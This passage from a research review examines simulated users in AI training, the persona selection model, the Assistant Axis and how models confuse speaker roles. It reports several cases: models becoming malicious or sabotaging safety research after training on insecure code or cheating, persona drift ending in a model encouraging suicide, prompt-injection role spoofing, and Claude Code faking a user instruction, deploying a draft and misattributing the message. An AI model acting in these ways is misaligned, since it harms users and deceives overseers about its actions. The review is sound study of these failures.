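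The simulator in this experiment also differed from the one that had done so well at ending conversations, because Naous and colleagues blocked the token for ending them. They discarded and regenerated any message over 25 words, because longer ones tended to give away the whole problem. They also blocked certain opening words and removed verbatim repetitions, since unfiltered output wasn't good enough. Some of the terseness that made the assistant's job harder therefore came from the filter. Microsoft, which released the model for research use, recommends similar filters and warns that UserLM sometimes invents requirements that conflict with the task.

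A lower assistant score alone can't show that a simulator is realistic, because any source of noise would lower the score. Testing realism requires a comparison with people on the same tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, and had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same agent.

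To compare the two groups on a given habit, they used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient,

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100,$$

where $M$ is how often the simulator shows the habit and $H$ how often people do. If people were polite in 20% of messages and a simulator in 60%, the simulator would score 50. The overall index averages four groups of such habits with two further scores, one for how closely the agent's success rate matches its rate with people and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match theirs.

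The results support the complaint about assistants. The prompted simulators were too cooperative and too uniform, gave all their details up front, and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with these simulators than with people. But UserLM did worse overall, scoring 62.0 on the index against 71.2 for GPT-4o. The best simulator, at 76.0, was DeepSeek-V3.1, an ordinary assistant with a prompt. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7. UserLM was closer to people than GPT-4o was in how it reacted to the agent's errors, but much further from them in how it gave out information.

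The agent's success rate also differed more from its rate with people when UserLM simulated the user (14 percentage points on average) than when GPT-4o did (10 points). The figures varied too much between groups of participants for this difference to be firm, but it doesn't support the idea that UserLM's lower scores are more accurate.

The comparison may put UserLM at a disadvantage, because it learned from open-ended chats with a vague intent, while τ-bench customers have detailed instructions. The participants were also paid to act out a complaint and had no money of their own at stake. Zhou and colleagues studied models that were already trained, so they can't say how a user model trained on customer-service logs would have scored.

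### Rewarding a simulated person for staying in character

UserLM imitates users in general, but some training needs a simulated user who stays one particular person, such as a patient with depression or a pupil who learns best by discussion. Prompted assistants are bad at this. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients who are depressed at the start of a conversation and cheerful a turn or two later. In earlier work on tutoring, a simulated student could easily be talked into a learning style that was simpler to teach, so a tutor in training could earn reward by changing the student instead of teaching better.

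Abdulhai and colleagues reversed the usual setup by training the simulated user with reinforcement learning and keeping the assistant fixed. They defined three measures of consistency, each scored by a judge model that answers yes or no. The first checks each line against the description of the person. The second checks each line against everything the simulated person has said before, and a single contradiction is enough for the line to fail. The third uses questions about the person, such as whether they enjoy crowds, and checks whether the conversation and the description imply the same answers.

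The reward was based on the first of these checks. For a conversation in which the simulated person speaks $T$ lines $r_1, \dots, r_T$, the overall score is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t),$$

where $P$ is the description and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds the line consistent and 0 if it doesn't. So a patient who stays in character for eight lines out of ten scores 0.8.

| Simulated person | Llama-8B before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
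|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

Reinforcement learning made a large difference for the student and the patient, but ordinary fine-tuning did just as well for the chat partner. The judge agreed with human raters somewhat more often than the raters agreed with one another, so the score tracks something people recognise as consistency.

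It is less clear whether the reward tracks realism. One simulated patient is Henry, a 47-year-old construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. He brushes off the therapist's questions for several turns, then admits he is afraid people will find out he isn't as put together as he pretends. The judge marks this line as inconsistent because Henry doesn't talk about his feelings. But much of a therapist's job is to help someone like Henry say such things. A therapist model that practised only on patients trained with this reward might learn that nothing it says has any effect. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of this kind, and they did not compare their simulated patients with real ones.

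### Training a simulator to fool a detector

In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) rewarded a user simulator based on how its conversations compared with real ones. Most of them work at Slingshot AI, which runs a mental health chatbot called Ash. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant on up to 160,000 sessions with Ash's users, giving it each user's background and a summary of earlier sessions. Fine-tuning made the simulator much more like real users overall, but with the largest dataset it also became repetitive, relying on common phrases and losing rare ones.

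To correct this, they trained a second model, the discriminator, to read a session and estimate after each user message the probability $p_t$ that the user is real. A message's reward is the change it makes to the log-odds,

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

A message that lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.2 gets a reward of −1.39. The program finds the two messages with the lowest rewards, samples eight alternatives for each, and keeps a pair for training if the better message has a positive reward and the worse one a negative reward. The simulator is trained on these pairs with DPO, the method used for CollabLLM. Then a new discriminator is trained to detect the improved simulator, and the cycle repeats. Replacing the discriminator each time makes it harder for the simulator to succeed by exploiting the weaknesses of a single discriminator.

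After three rounds, team members who saw a real and a simulated session side by side identified the real one 55% of the time, down from 67% before the first round. Guessing would give 50%. Each figure is based on 100 pairs, so either could be off by almost ten points.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the simulator could predict a chatbot's failures. They ran 14 versions of the chatbot with real and simulated users and had a model count the faulty replies. The correlation between the two failure rates rose from 0.528 before the adversarial rounds to 0.818 after the second, and was 0.781 after the third. This is better evidence than a drop in an assistant's score, because it compares failures with simulated users to failures with real ones. However, a prompted Llama without fine-tuning reached 0.629, higher than the fine-tuned simulator before the adversarial rounds, and 14 chatbots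 are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

DIAL started from a model already trained as an assistant, which Naous and colleagues advise against. Its output still came very close to real sessions, which suggests that further training can remove much of the assistant behavior a model shows when it plays the user. However, nobody has run DIAL from a base model to compare.

### The limits of conversation logs

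Every method that learns from real users depends on which users left a record. UserLM's records came from one research collection of English conversations, and Ivey and colleagues note that the chatbot in them was typically GPT-3.5. People adjust to what an assistant can do, so someone who had to ask GPT-3.5 for a program in small steps may give a current model the whole job in one message. A simulator trained on the old logs would still ask in small steps.

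Privacy restricts the supply of real conversations most where realistic users matter most. Ash's users consented to research on their conversations with identifying details removed, but Zhu and colleagues can't release the transcripts, so outsiders can't check the simulator against them. To test DIAL on public data, they used MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which paid workers played both customer and agent from prepared instructions. DIAL made the simulated customers' language more varied and closer to the workers'. Because the workers were playing roles, the test can't show how well DIAL captures people with needs of their own.

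The claim that better simulators would produce better assistants must also be tested separately. Naous and colleagues used UserLM only to evaluate an assistant, and neither Abdulhai and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant with their simulators. The comparison by Suh and colleagues directly supports the claim, but people preferred the assistant that learned with a trained user model by only a modest margin.

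## The view that the assistant is a character who can appear in any turn

On a third view, simulated users tend to sound like assistants because the Assistant is a character that a model may write into anyone's turns. The problem would then go beyond stilted user text, since a conversation between two copies of a model might contain the Assistant twice, once under the user's name.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the theory behind this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and credit the idea to many earlier writers. They start from what a model must do to predict text. In one of their examples, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Pre-training on stories, interviews and forum arguments therefore teaches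 a model to write many characters, or personas. Post-training, which covers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then refines one of them, the Assistant.

### How one training example changes the character

Marks and colleagues offer a rule for predicting the effects of training. When developers train a model to give the reply $y$ to the input $x$, one should ask what sort of character would say $y$ in that situation, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In the formal version of the persona selection model, pre-training leaves the model with a range of hypotheses about the Assistant, each with some probability. Every training example shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the reply. If training followed Bayes' rule exactly, the new probability of a hypothesis $h$ would be

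$$P(h \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(y \mid x, h')\,P(h')}.$$

Suppose a user asks for ordinary code, and the reply in the training data contains a security hole. The table uses invented numbers to compare three hypotheses about who would write such a reply. The last two columns cover the case where the user explicitly asked for insecure code.

| Character | Before training | Chance of insecure code, ordinary request | After | Chance of insecure code, on request | After |
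|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and competent | 95% | 1% | 37% | 80% | 95.1% |
| Malicious | 2% | 50% | 39% | 90% | 2.3% |
| Sarcastic | 3% | 20% | 24% | 70% | 2.6% |

One unrequested example raises the probability of the malicious character from 2% to 39%, and a second would raise it to 79%. A requested example barely changes it, because a helpful character would have written the same code.

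Fine-tuning changes real models much more slowly, but experiments have produced the same pattern. Marks and colleagues describe models that, after fine-tuning on insecure code, expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. When researchers changed the users' messages to request insecure code and trained on the same replies, the models didn't become broadly malicious. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, reports a similar result with Claude. Training it to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research, and explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented this. Because these experiments changed the training, they are good evidence that the user's turn can determine what a model learns about the Assistant from a reply.

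Small features of style can have the same effect. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, giving the number of US states as 38.

They don't take the comparison with Bayes' rule literally. They think the evidence doesn't support the claim that fine-tuning only updates a model's hypotheses.

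### What the theory implies for self-chat

Marks and colleagues don't discuss training on conversations that a model wrote alone, so the implications for self-chat are inferences from their rule.

When developers mask the user's turns, $y$ is always an assistant reply, and the simulated user's messages are part of $x$. Suppose the assistant answers a request in full without asking questions. If the user specified every detail, almost any competent assistant would do this, so the example gives little evidence about character. But if the user left out half the details, the same reply is evidence of an assistant who guesses. Unrealistic users could therefore change the Assistant's character even if they didn't resemble the Assistant.

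Whether a resemblance adds to the danger depends on whether the Assistant appears only in its own turns. If it does, a simulated user is a separate character, and training on the user's words would mainly change how the model writes users. Those users might still be unrealistic, but their turns would not add the Assistant's traits to the data.

The alternative is what Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage", in which post-training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes. A simple way to picture this is as a mixture. If $\lambda$ is the share of user messages that the Assistant in effect writes, then the probability of a user message $u$ is

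$$p(u) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{user}}(u) + \lambda\,p_{\text{Assistant}}(u).$$

Suppose real users end 10% of conversations with thanks and the Assistant would end 90% that way. With $\lambda = 0.25$, simulated users would end 30% of conversations with thanks, three times as often as real users do.

Both leakage and the view that assistants make poor users can explain tidy, polite user messages. Only leakage predicts that simulated users will also share traits unrelated to writing well, such as the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues report a hint of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which, when continuing a user's turn, tended to predict that a coin would land on the side that led to the task the Assistant prefers.

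Role play in fiction suggests how such leakage might look in a simulated customer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had models take over characters partway through books and scripts. At each decision, they compared the character's action with what the same model did without the persona. In about three out of four choices, the model's default action was one the character would accept. Where the two differed, the default was more cautious. A simulated customer with the same caution might accept the first refund offer when a real one would ask for a manager. Because the study compared finished models, it doesn't show whether the caution comes from assistant training or was there before.

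### Where the goals might come from

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant explains. They most want to know where the system's agency lies, meaning its preferences about the future and its ability to act on them. They describe a range of possible answers, which lead to different expectations about the user turns a model writes. The table's expectations for the router and the actor are this report's inferences, because Marks and colleagues consider text outside the Assistant's turns only under the other three views.

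| View | Where the goals come from | What to expect in user turns |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The characters alone. The model runs the simulation and wants nothing | Users with wishes of their own, unless the Assistant's traits leak |
| Router | Partly from a simple mechanism that picks which character appears | Little consistent effect, since the mechanism developed for assistant turns |
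| Actor | Another human-like character, who is playing the Assistant | The actor's aims may show in both parts |
| Narrative | The story in which the Assistant appears | Events tend to go the way the Assistant would like |
| Shoggoth | The model itself, whose goals may be alien to people | User turns reflect the same preferences as the Assistant's |

People who work on AI draw the model as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask that represents the Assistant. Under this view, the model could stop playing the Assistant whenever that suited its goals. A router, which chooses between characters, would always have to use one of them, but it could still pursue a goal that none of them has. For example, if developers rewarded a model for keeping people talking, the model might learn to switch between characters until one held the user's attention.

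An actor may play a character faithfully or unfaithfully. Marks and colleagues imagine an unfaithful actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. An unfaithful actor inside a model could do something similar when playing either the user or the assistant in a self-chat, while a faithful one would show no sign of itself in either role.

Observations by Marks and colleagues count against the extreme views. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting. The model wrote no poem and continued with the formatting code of a programming notebook, as if the sentence had come from such a file. A model with strong goals of its own would presumably show them here too. Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, again outside any conversation. It always changed the subject,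 whereas a model that only predicted likely text would have continued the list.

Which of these views is right affects what we can conclude from a realistic user simulator. If the Assistant's traits merely leak into user turns, training on enough real user messages should weaken them. But a model with goals of its own could learn to write exactly like a person and still steer the conversation.

### The Assistant Axis

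If the Assistant is one character among many, researchers should be able to locate it among the others inside a model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* with three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They used the models' activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes each token.

They instructed each model to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester, a ghost and a hive. Five different instructions per role and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers for each role. A judge model removed answers in which the model had not taken on the role. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations over the remaining answers, so that a long list of numbers, a vector, represented each role. They also averaged the activations from answers that the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between this default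 vector $a$ and the mean of the $N$ role vectors $r_i$:

$$v = a - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i.$$

A large component along $v$ means that the model is close to its usual Assistant.

Any two groups of answers will differ in some direction, so the formula alone doesn't show that this direction matters. Lu and colleagues therefore also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differed most from one another, leaving out the default Assistant. In all three models, this direction was similar to the axis, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant, when projected onto this direction, lay almost at the consultants' end.

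The researchers also changed the activations directly. When they told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Anthropic reports that pushing activations toward the Assistant made the models more resistant to role-playing prompts. The user is also a role, so a model that developers have fixed firmly in the Assistant's character may be worse at simulating users. This would fit Naous and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o kept to the user's role less often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, although nobody has measured where those two models lie on such an axis.

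The direction is also meaningful in models that have only been pre-trained. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma and a slightly older Llama and used it to push the corresponding base models towards the Assistant as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. This supports the claim that post-training builds on characters the model already has. The base models' training data might also have included text about earlier chatbots, so the result doesn't show that the Assistant comes entirely from human characters.

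### Drift in conversations with simulated users

Lu and colleagues next measured how far the Assistant moves during a conversation. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the user, working from a short biography and a topic. Each combination of models produced 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. A person checked that the transcripts seemed natural.

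The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved much further away in the conversations about emotional problems and AI, whichever model played the user. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant, while accounts of personal distress and demands that the model stop hiding behind its training moved it away.

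In a longer test conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama gradually presented itself as the user's romantic companion and eventually encouraged the user's thoughts of suicide.

Because of this persona drift, the choice of simulated users matters for training. A simulator that mostly writes calm, well-specified requests trains the Assistant in conversations where its character is already stable. An assistant model can write distressed messages when instructed to, as these three did, but a pipeline that leaves the user's mood to the simulator may produce few of them. These points about training are inferences, because Lu and colleagues studied finished models and didn't train any on the conversations. Their drift experiment also measured only the assistant's replies. Applying the same measurement to user turns that a model wrote itself would show how close those turns are to the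 Assistant.

To prevent drift, they set a minimum $\tau$ for the component along the axis. With $v$ scaled to length one, the program replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

With a minimum of 5, the method raises a component of 2 by 3 units in the Assistant's direction and leaves a component of 7 unchanged. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that cast the model as a harmful character, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The tests did not include playing a user. Applying the same minimum while the model writes the user's turns might well make the simulated users more like the Assistant.

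### Whether there was an Assistant to select

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) gives a different account of the Assistant's origin in *the void*. According to a summary in *Jan's shortform*, a set of notes on an online forum, the data for the earliest assistants contained no examples of a helpful AI assistant. Developers gave models only a loose description of such a character and asked them to predict what it would say. More of the character emerged as text about AI systems entered the training data of later models. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) describes the result as a character with a job description but no biography, no memory between conversations and no settled idea of what it is.

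This view is compatible with much of the persona selection model, and Marks and colleagues cite the essay as a forerunner. They also describe an experiment that supports the essay's claim about text on AI. When researchers added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pre-training data, the finished assistant behaved worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better.

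*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) presents a related hypothesis that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. It defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. This suggests another way self-chat could cause problems. If a model learns about speakers from what their texts have in common, a shared style on both sides of a transcript is weak evidence that they are the same speaker. The chat template's labels are evidence that they are different, and it is unclear how a model would weigh these two kinds of evidence.

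An underspecified Assistant would also leak into simulated user turns differently from a well-defined one. A well-defined character should give simulated users the same preferences whatever the topic. If much of the character is undefined, the model has to fill the gaps from the conversation. A real user would bring in something from outside the model, but in self-chat both speakers come from a model with the same gaps. They might then copy each other, and their shared manner could differ from one transcript to the next.

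### Self-models and the Assistant's special position

On the self-modelling account, developers are less free to choose a character than the comparison with an author suggests, because a model also receives evidence about what it is. Its pre-training data contains a lot of writing about language models, and in reinforcement learning it runs code and receives the results. A model playing President Kennedy would keep getting Python errors and could use far more programming languages than Kennedy could. An AI assistant character fits this evidence much better, so training should favour it. The account predicts that it would be hard to train a model on coding tasks and have it still model itself as Kennedy.

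If this is right, reinforcement learning should help a model distinguish its own part from the user's, since it acts and sees the consequences only as the assistant. Self-chat gives it less evidence of which part is its own. For example, a model playing a customer with a broken phone never has to show anyone the phone, and the copy playing the assistant accepts whatever the customer says. These are again inferences, and testing them would require an experiment that compares the two kinds of training.

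The essay *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* questions whether the theory still applies to models that reason at length before answering. It argues that these models outperform larger, older ones because they do something other than simulate a character, but acknowledges that Claude kept a somewhat similar persona after being trained to reason this way. Marks and colleagues saw no sign that their theory became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could in future. If it did, simulated users would affect an assistant more through the rewards they lead to than through what its replies imply about its character.

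Researchers also disagree about whether the Assistant is privileged, meaning that a model treats it differently from every other character. The argument for privilege is that post-training usually adjusts only the Assistant's words, and often rewards them for succeeding at a task instead of for being likely text. Others argue that the Assistant shares most of its internal mechanisms with other characters. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion in a text was as easy to detect from the activations of base models as from those of their post-trained versions. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants picked up traits from human characters in stories used for fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues warn, however, that current methods may be better at finding features that survive from pre-training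 than at finding new ones.

The Assistant's privileged status could either preserve or damage the model's ability to write user turns. If post-training gives the Assistant mechanisms that operate only in its own turns, the model can still write other people. If the Assistant instead takes over mechanisms that every character uses, simulated users will come to resemble it. Claude Opus 4.6's notebook code suggests that this takeover is far from complete in text without a chat format. User turns, however, appear inside that format and are much closer to the text that post-training changes.

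## Do models keep the user's text apart from their own?

Whether the Assistant can take over a user's turn depends partly on how well the model tells the two speakers apart. It can use the markers in the chat template or the style of the writing. In ordinary conversations, both cues nearly always indicate the same speaker, so a model could learn to use either one.

### Why a model might learn the wrong cue

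A model can reliably tell whose turn it is reading by going back to the marker that opened the turn and reading the name next to it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, argue that a network with only two layers could follow this simple rule. But a model won't necessarily learn it in training, because cruder rules work almost as well on ordinary conversations. For example, a model could treat any short instruction as the user's.

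Suppose a program estimates the probability that the assistant wrote a message. Let $m$ be 1 if the message has the assistant's marker and −1 if it has the user's, and let $s$ be 1 if the style is the assistant's and −1 if it is a typical user's. The program computes

$$P(\text{assistant}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(am+bs)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the weights it gives to the marker and the style. The table compares three invented versions of the program.

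| Version | Ordinary assistant message | Ordinary user message | User's marker, assistant's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only ($a=4$, $b=0$) | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Both equally ($a=2$, $b=2$) | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| Style only ($a=0$, $b=4$) | 98% | 2% | 98% |

On ordinary messages the three versions give identical answers, so a test on such messages can't reveal which one a model has learned.

Edelman and colleagues observed the problem in a very small model trained from scratch on artificial conversations between a user, an assistant and a software tool. Each speaker used words in different proportions. Most of the pre-training text had no speaker labels. The next stage put special markers around each message and masked everything except the assistant's messages. The model then handled ordinary conversations almost perfectly, but it attended to the words and ignored the markers, so it misidentified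 the speaker when a tool message was made of user-like words. Further training on misleading messages, with the correct replies as targets, shifted its attention to the markers.

Finished models also differ in which cue they follow. When the researchers packed several real messages into one and asked where a snippet came from, the misleading text rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash but fooled GPT-5.4 more often. It fooled Qwen3.5-27B completely until they fine-tuned the model on similar examples.

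*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) reports other shortcuts. Models fine-tuned to distinguish trusted instructions in a system turn from untrusted text in a user turn partly learned to rely on the type of task and on how close the text was to the start of the conversation. Increasing the difference between the two roles in the numbers that mark each token's position made the models much better at telling the roles apart.

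### When the user writes like the assistant

When simulated users write in the assistant's style, style becomes a less reliable guide to who wrote a message, though the role markers stay correct. Suppose a training set has as many user turns as assistant turns, and a share $q$ of the user turns are in the assistant's style. The probability that a message in that style is the assistant's is then $1/(1+q)$, which is 100% if no user turns are in that style, 67% if half are, and 50% if all are.

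This could push a model to rely more on the markers. The training data would now include the last column of the table above, where the program that relies on style gets the answer wrong. Correcting that error would raise $a$ and lower $b$. By this argument, self-chat would make a model better at telling the speakers apart.

A language model is normally trained to predict the next token of a reply, not to identify who wrote each message, so tracking the speaker helps it only when the right reply depends on the speaker. For example, if someone suggested reinstalling an app three turns ago, whether the assistant should now explain or assess the suggestion depends on who made it. This distinction seldom matters in self-chats like Baize's, because the user asks and the assistant answers, so a question mark identifies the user even when both sides' writing is equally polished.

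Mistakes in the generated data could weaken the role markers. *DuplexGen* (2026), which describes a pipeline for training spoken assistants, reports that its text generators occasionally wrote a user's turn in the assistant's voice, or the reverse. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), two agents simulated counselling sessions, and the one playing the patient sometimes drifted into the counsellor's role after several turns. If developers keep such conversations, the model learns that a turn's label doesn't reliably show which role the speaker is playing. Masking the user's turns doesn't fix this when the assistant's turn sounds like a user, because the model still trains on that turn.

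No published experiment appears to have trained a model on user turns it wrote itself and then measured how it tells the speakers apart. A small model trained by Edelman and colleagues supports the hopeful argument, since examples whose words didn't match their speaker labels made it rely more on the labels. But they designed those examples so that the correct reply depended on the true speaker, and in self-chat it often doesn't.

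### A gardening conversation with the wrong markers

The evidence is better on how finished models handle the conflict. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. They took passages of ordinary web text and placed each one in five kinds of turn: system, user, assistant, tool output and the model's private reasoning. Because the words were identical in all five, a probe could only learn how the role markers affected the activations. A probe trained on real conversations might have learned to recognise each role's writing style instead. For every token, the trained probe then gave the probability that the model represented that token as belonging to each role.

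Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A beginner asks how to grow tomatoes, then asks whether to plant them indoors or outdoors in Austin, Texas. Before each answer, the model reasons in short notes about what the user wants. They ran the same text through the model with the correct markers, with no markers, and with the whole conversation wrapped in a single user turn. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to the original role of each kind of text.

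| Text | Correct markers | No markers | All marked as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| Assistant's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the markers made almost no difference. When the markers labeled everything as the user's, the probe still classified the answers as the assistant's, giving the user a probability of only 1%. This is surprising because the probe was trained on text in which only the markers distinguished the roles. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents text marked as the assistant's and text that sounds like the assistant in much the same way, and that style has more influence than the markers when the two conflict.

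The researchers repeated the test on four models, using 200 conversations in which people had written the user messages and each model had written its own replies. When they marked everything as tool output, the probability that user messages belonged to the user fell slightly, from 84–99.7% to 76–88%. The probability that the assistant's replies belonged to the assistant stayed between 85% and 98%.

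Some of the cues are very small. In gpt-oss-20b's format, the private reasoning starts straight after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" later in a sentence. That token alone raised the probe's probability that the text was reasoning. For system text, position mattered more than markers, and the probe gave text further from the start a lower probability of being a system message. This is consistent with the shortcut described in *The Illusion of Role Separation*.

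Ye et al. and Edelman et al. both found that models often obey text that imitates a more trusted speaker, so the confusion affects behaviour as well as activations.

If these models read a simulated user's polished message during training, they may represent it largely as their own text. But the gardening test put a whole dialogue inside one user turn, with one marker at the start, whereas in self-chat a new marker precedes every message. Frequent markers might have more influence. Edelman and colleagues also call probes of this kind inconsistent, and they got more reliable ones by training on made-up conversations with several turns. Ye and colleagues studied only finished models, so their results can't show whether simulated users in the training data contributed to the confusion.

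### The self-index

When the style of the text is held constant, the turn markers can matter a good deal. For *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions without words such as "I" or "you". They placed each one in an assistant turn, a user turn and a system turn, then compared the model's activations. They say a model has a self-index if its activations distinguish the text in the assistant turn from the same text in the other two.

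They measured this with distances between the three versions. If $D_{US}$ is the distance between the user and system versions, and $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ are the distances from the assistant version to each of them, then

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU}+D_{AS})/2}.$$

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 6 units from each, $R_A$ is 0.33, while the corresponding ratios for the user and the system are both 1.5. A layer carries the index if $R_A$ is the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the test texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of the network carries the index.

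Of 25 open models from 14 developers, 13 had a self-index, and three more would qualify if the threshold were 70%. A model without the index may still register the markers for all three roles without treating its own role as special.

Li and colleagues also asked the models directly who had written the message. For text in an assistant turn, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77, compared with at most 0.07 for the same text elsewhere. Seven of the 25 models recognised their own messages by this test, and all seven had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, an overlap this complete would occur about four times in a thousand. The other six models with a self-index did not recognise their own messages.

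Editing the activations showed that the index matters for recognition. In six of the models, the researchers replaced the part of the activations that carried the index with the values from the user version, and the models then almost never identified the message as their own. The reverse edit made them identify user messages as their own more often, and editing random parts of the activations had little effect. These edits show how finished models recognise their messages, but not where the index comes from.

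The study by Li and colleagues includes the two gpt-oss models that Ye and colleagues tested, and both have a self-index and can recognise their own messages. The two sets of results are compatible because Li and colleagues used neutral text, so its style did not conflict with the marker. A model may follow the marker when the style is uninformative and follow the style when it resembles a particular speaker's, as it does in self-chat.

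The index sometimes also depends on incidental formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning section to the assistant's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues removed this section, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10, even though the turn still began with the word "assistant". The model did better when it could reason before answering, and still attributed 63% of its messages to itself. In the gpt-oss models, recognition mostly persisted after a similar change.

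Two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B have no self-index, so something about the training probably matters. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning in which a model acts through software and has to keep its own records apart from everything else it reads. They suggest comparing a model before and after such training. The same comparison could be made for self-chat, but neither comparison has been reported.

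### Models that wrote the user's next message

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) includes an early example of an assistant failing to keep the user's voice apart from its own. In a recording, the model suddenly says "No!" and continues in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI observed such imitation only rarely. It trained the model on replies in preset voices and added a separate classifier that stops the output if the model uses a different voice. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

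OpenAI doesn't explain why the model did this. The model may have started to predict the user's next turn, or it may still have been answering but picked up the wrong voice from the conversation.

There are similar reports about text. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent found them, then wrote itself a message that called the errors intentional and ended with "Please deploy." It published the draft and later insisted that the message had come from Dwyer. In *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer argues that this differs from ordinary hallucination because the agent is wrong about who is speaking. On the forum LessWrong, Young reports that while monitoring training runs, Claude Code sometimes wrote messages beginning with "Human:"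 and then followed them.

One commenter on Young's post suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to predict users, and another thought the markers had failed. These anecdotes can't settle the matter, because a fault in the software that assembles the conversation could produce the same transcript as a fault in the model.

### Echoing between customers and sellers

A model can also keep track of who said what and still stop playing its assigned role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at the software company Salesforce (2025) studied this in more than 2,500 conversations between two AI agents. They had customer agents book hotel rooms, buy cars and order industrial supplies from seller agents. They tested 22 customer models and settings against three sellers, for 66 configurations. Each agent had its own instructions, software tools and goals, and saw only the other's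 messages. A smaller set of tests used a doctor and a patient.

In one conversation, the hotel's agent offers late checkout for another $20, which would raise the price from $140 to $160 a night. The customer's agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, replies as if it were the hotel's: "I've saved that offer for you." It lists what the hotel will be "getting" and asks whether there is "anything else I can assist you with today". The hotel's agent ignores the role reversal and confirms the booking. In the study's sample instructions, the customer has a limit of $150, gains or loses a point for every dollar below or above it, and gets three points for late checkout. By those rules, adding late checkout lowers the customer's score from 10 points to −7.

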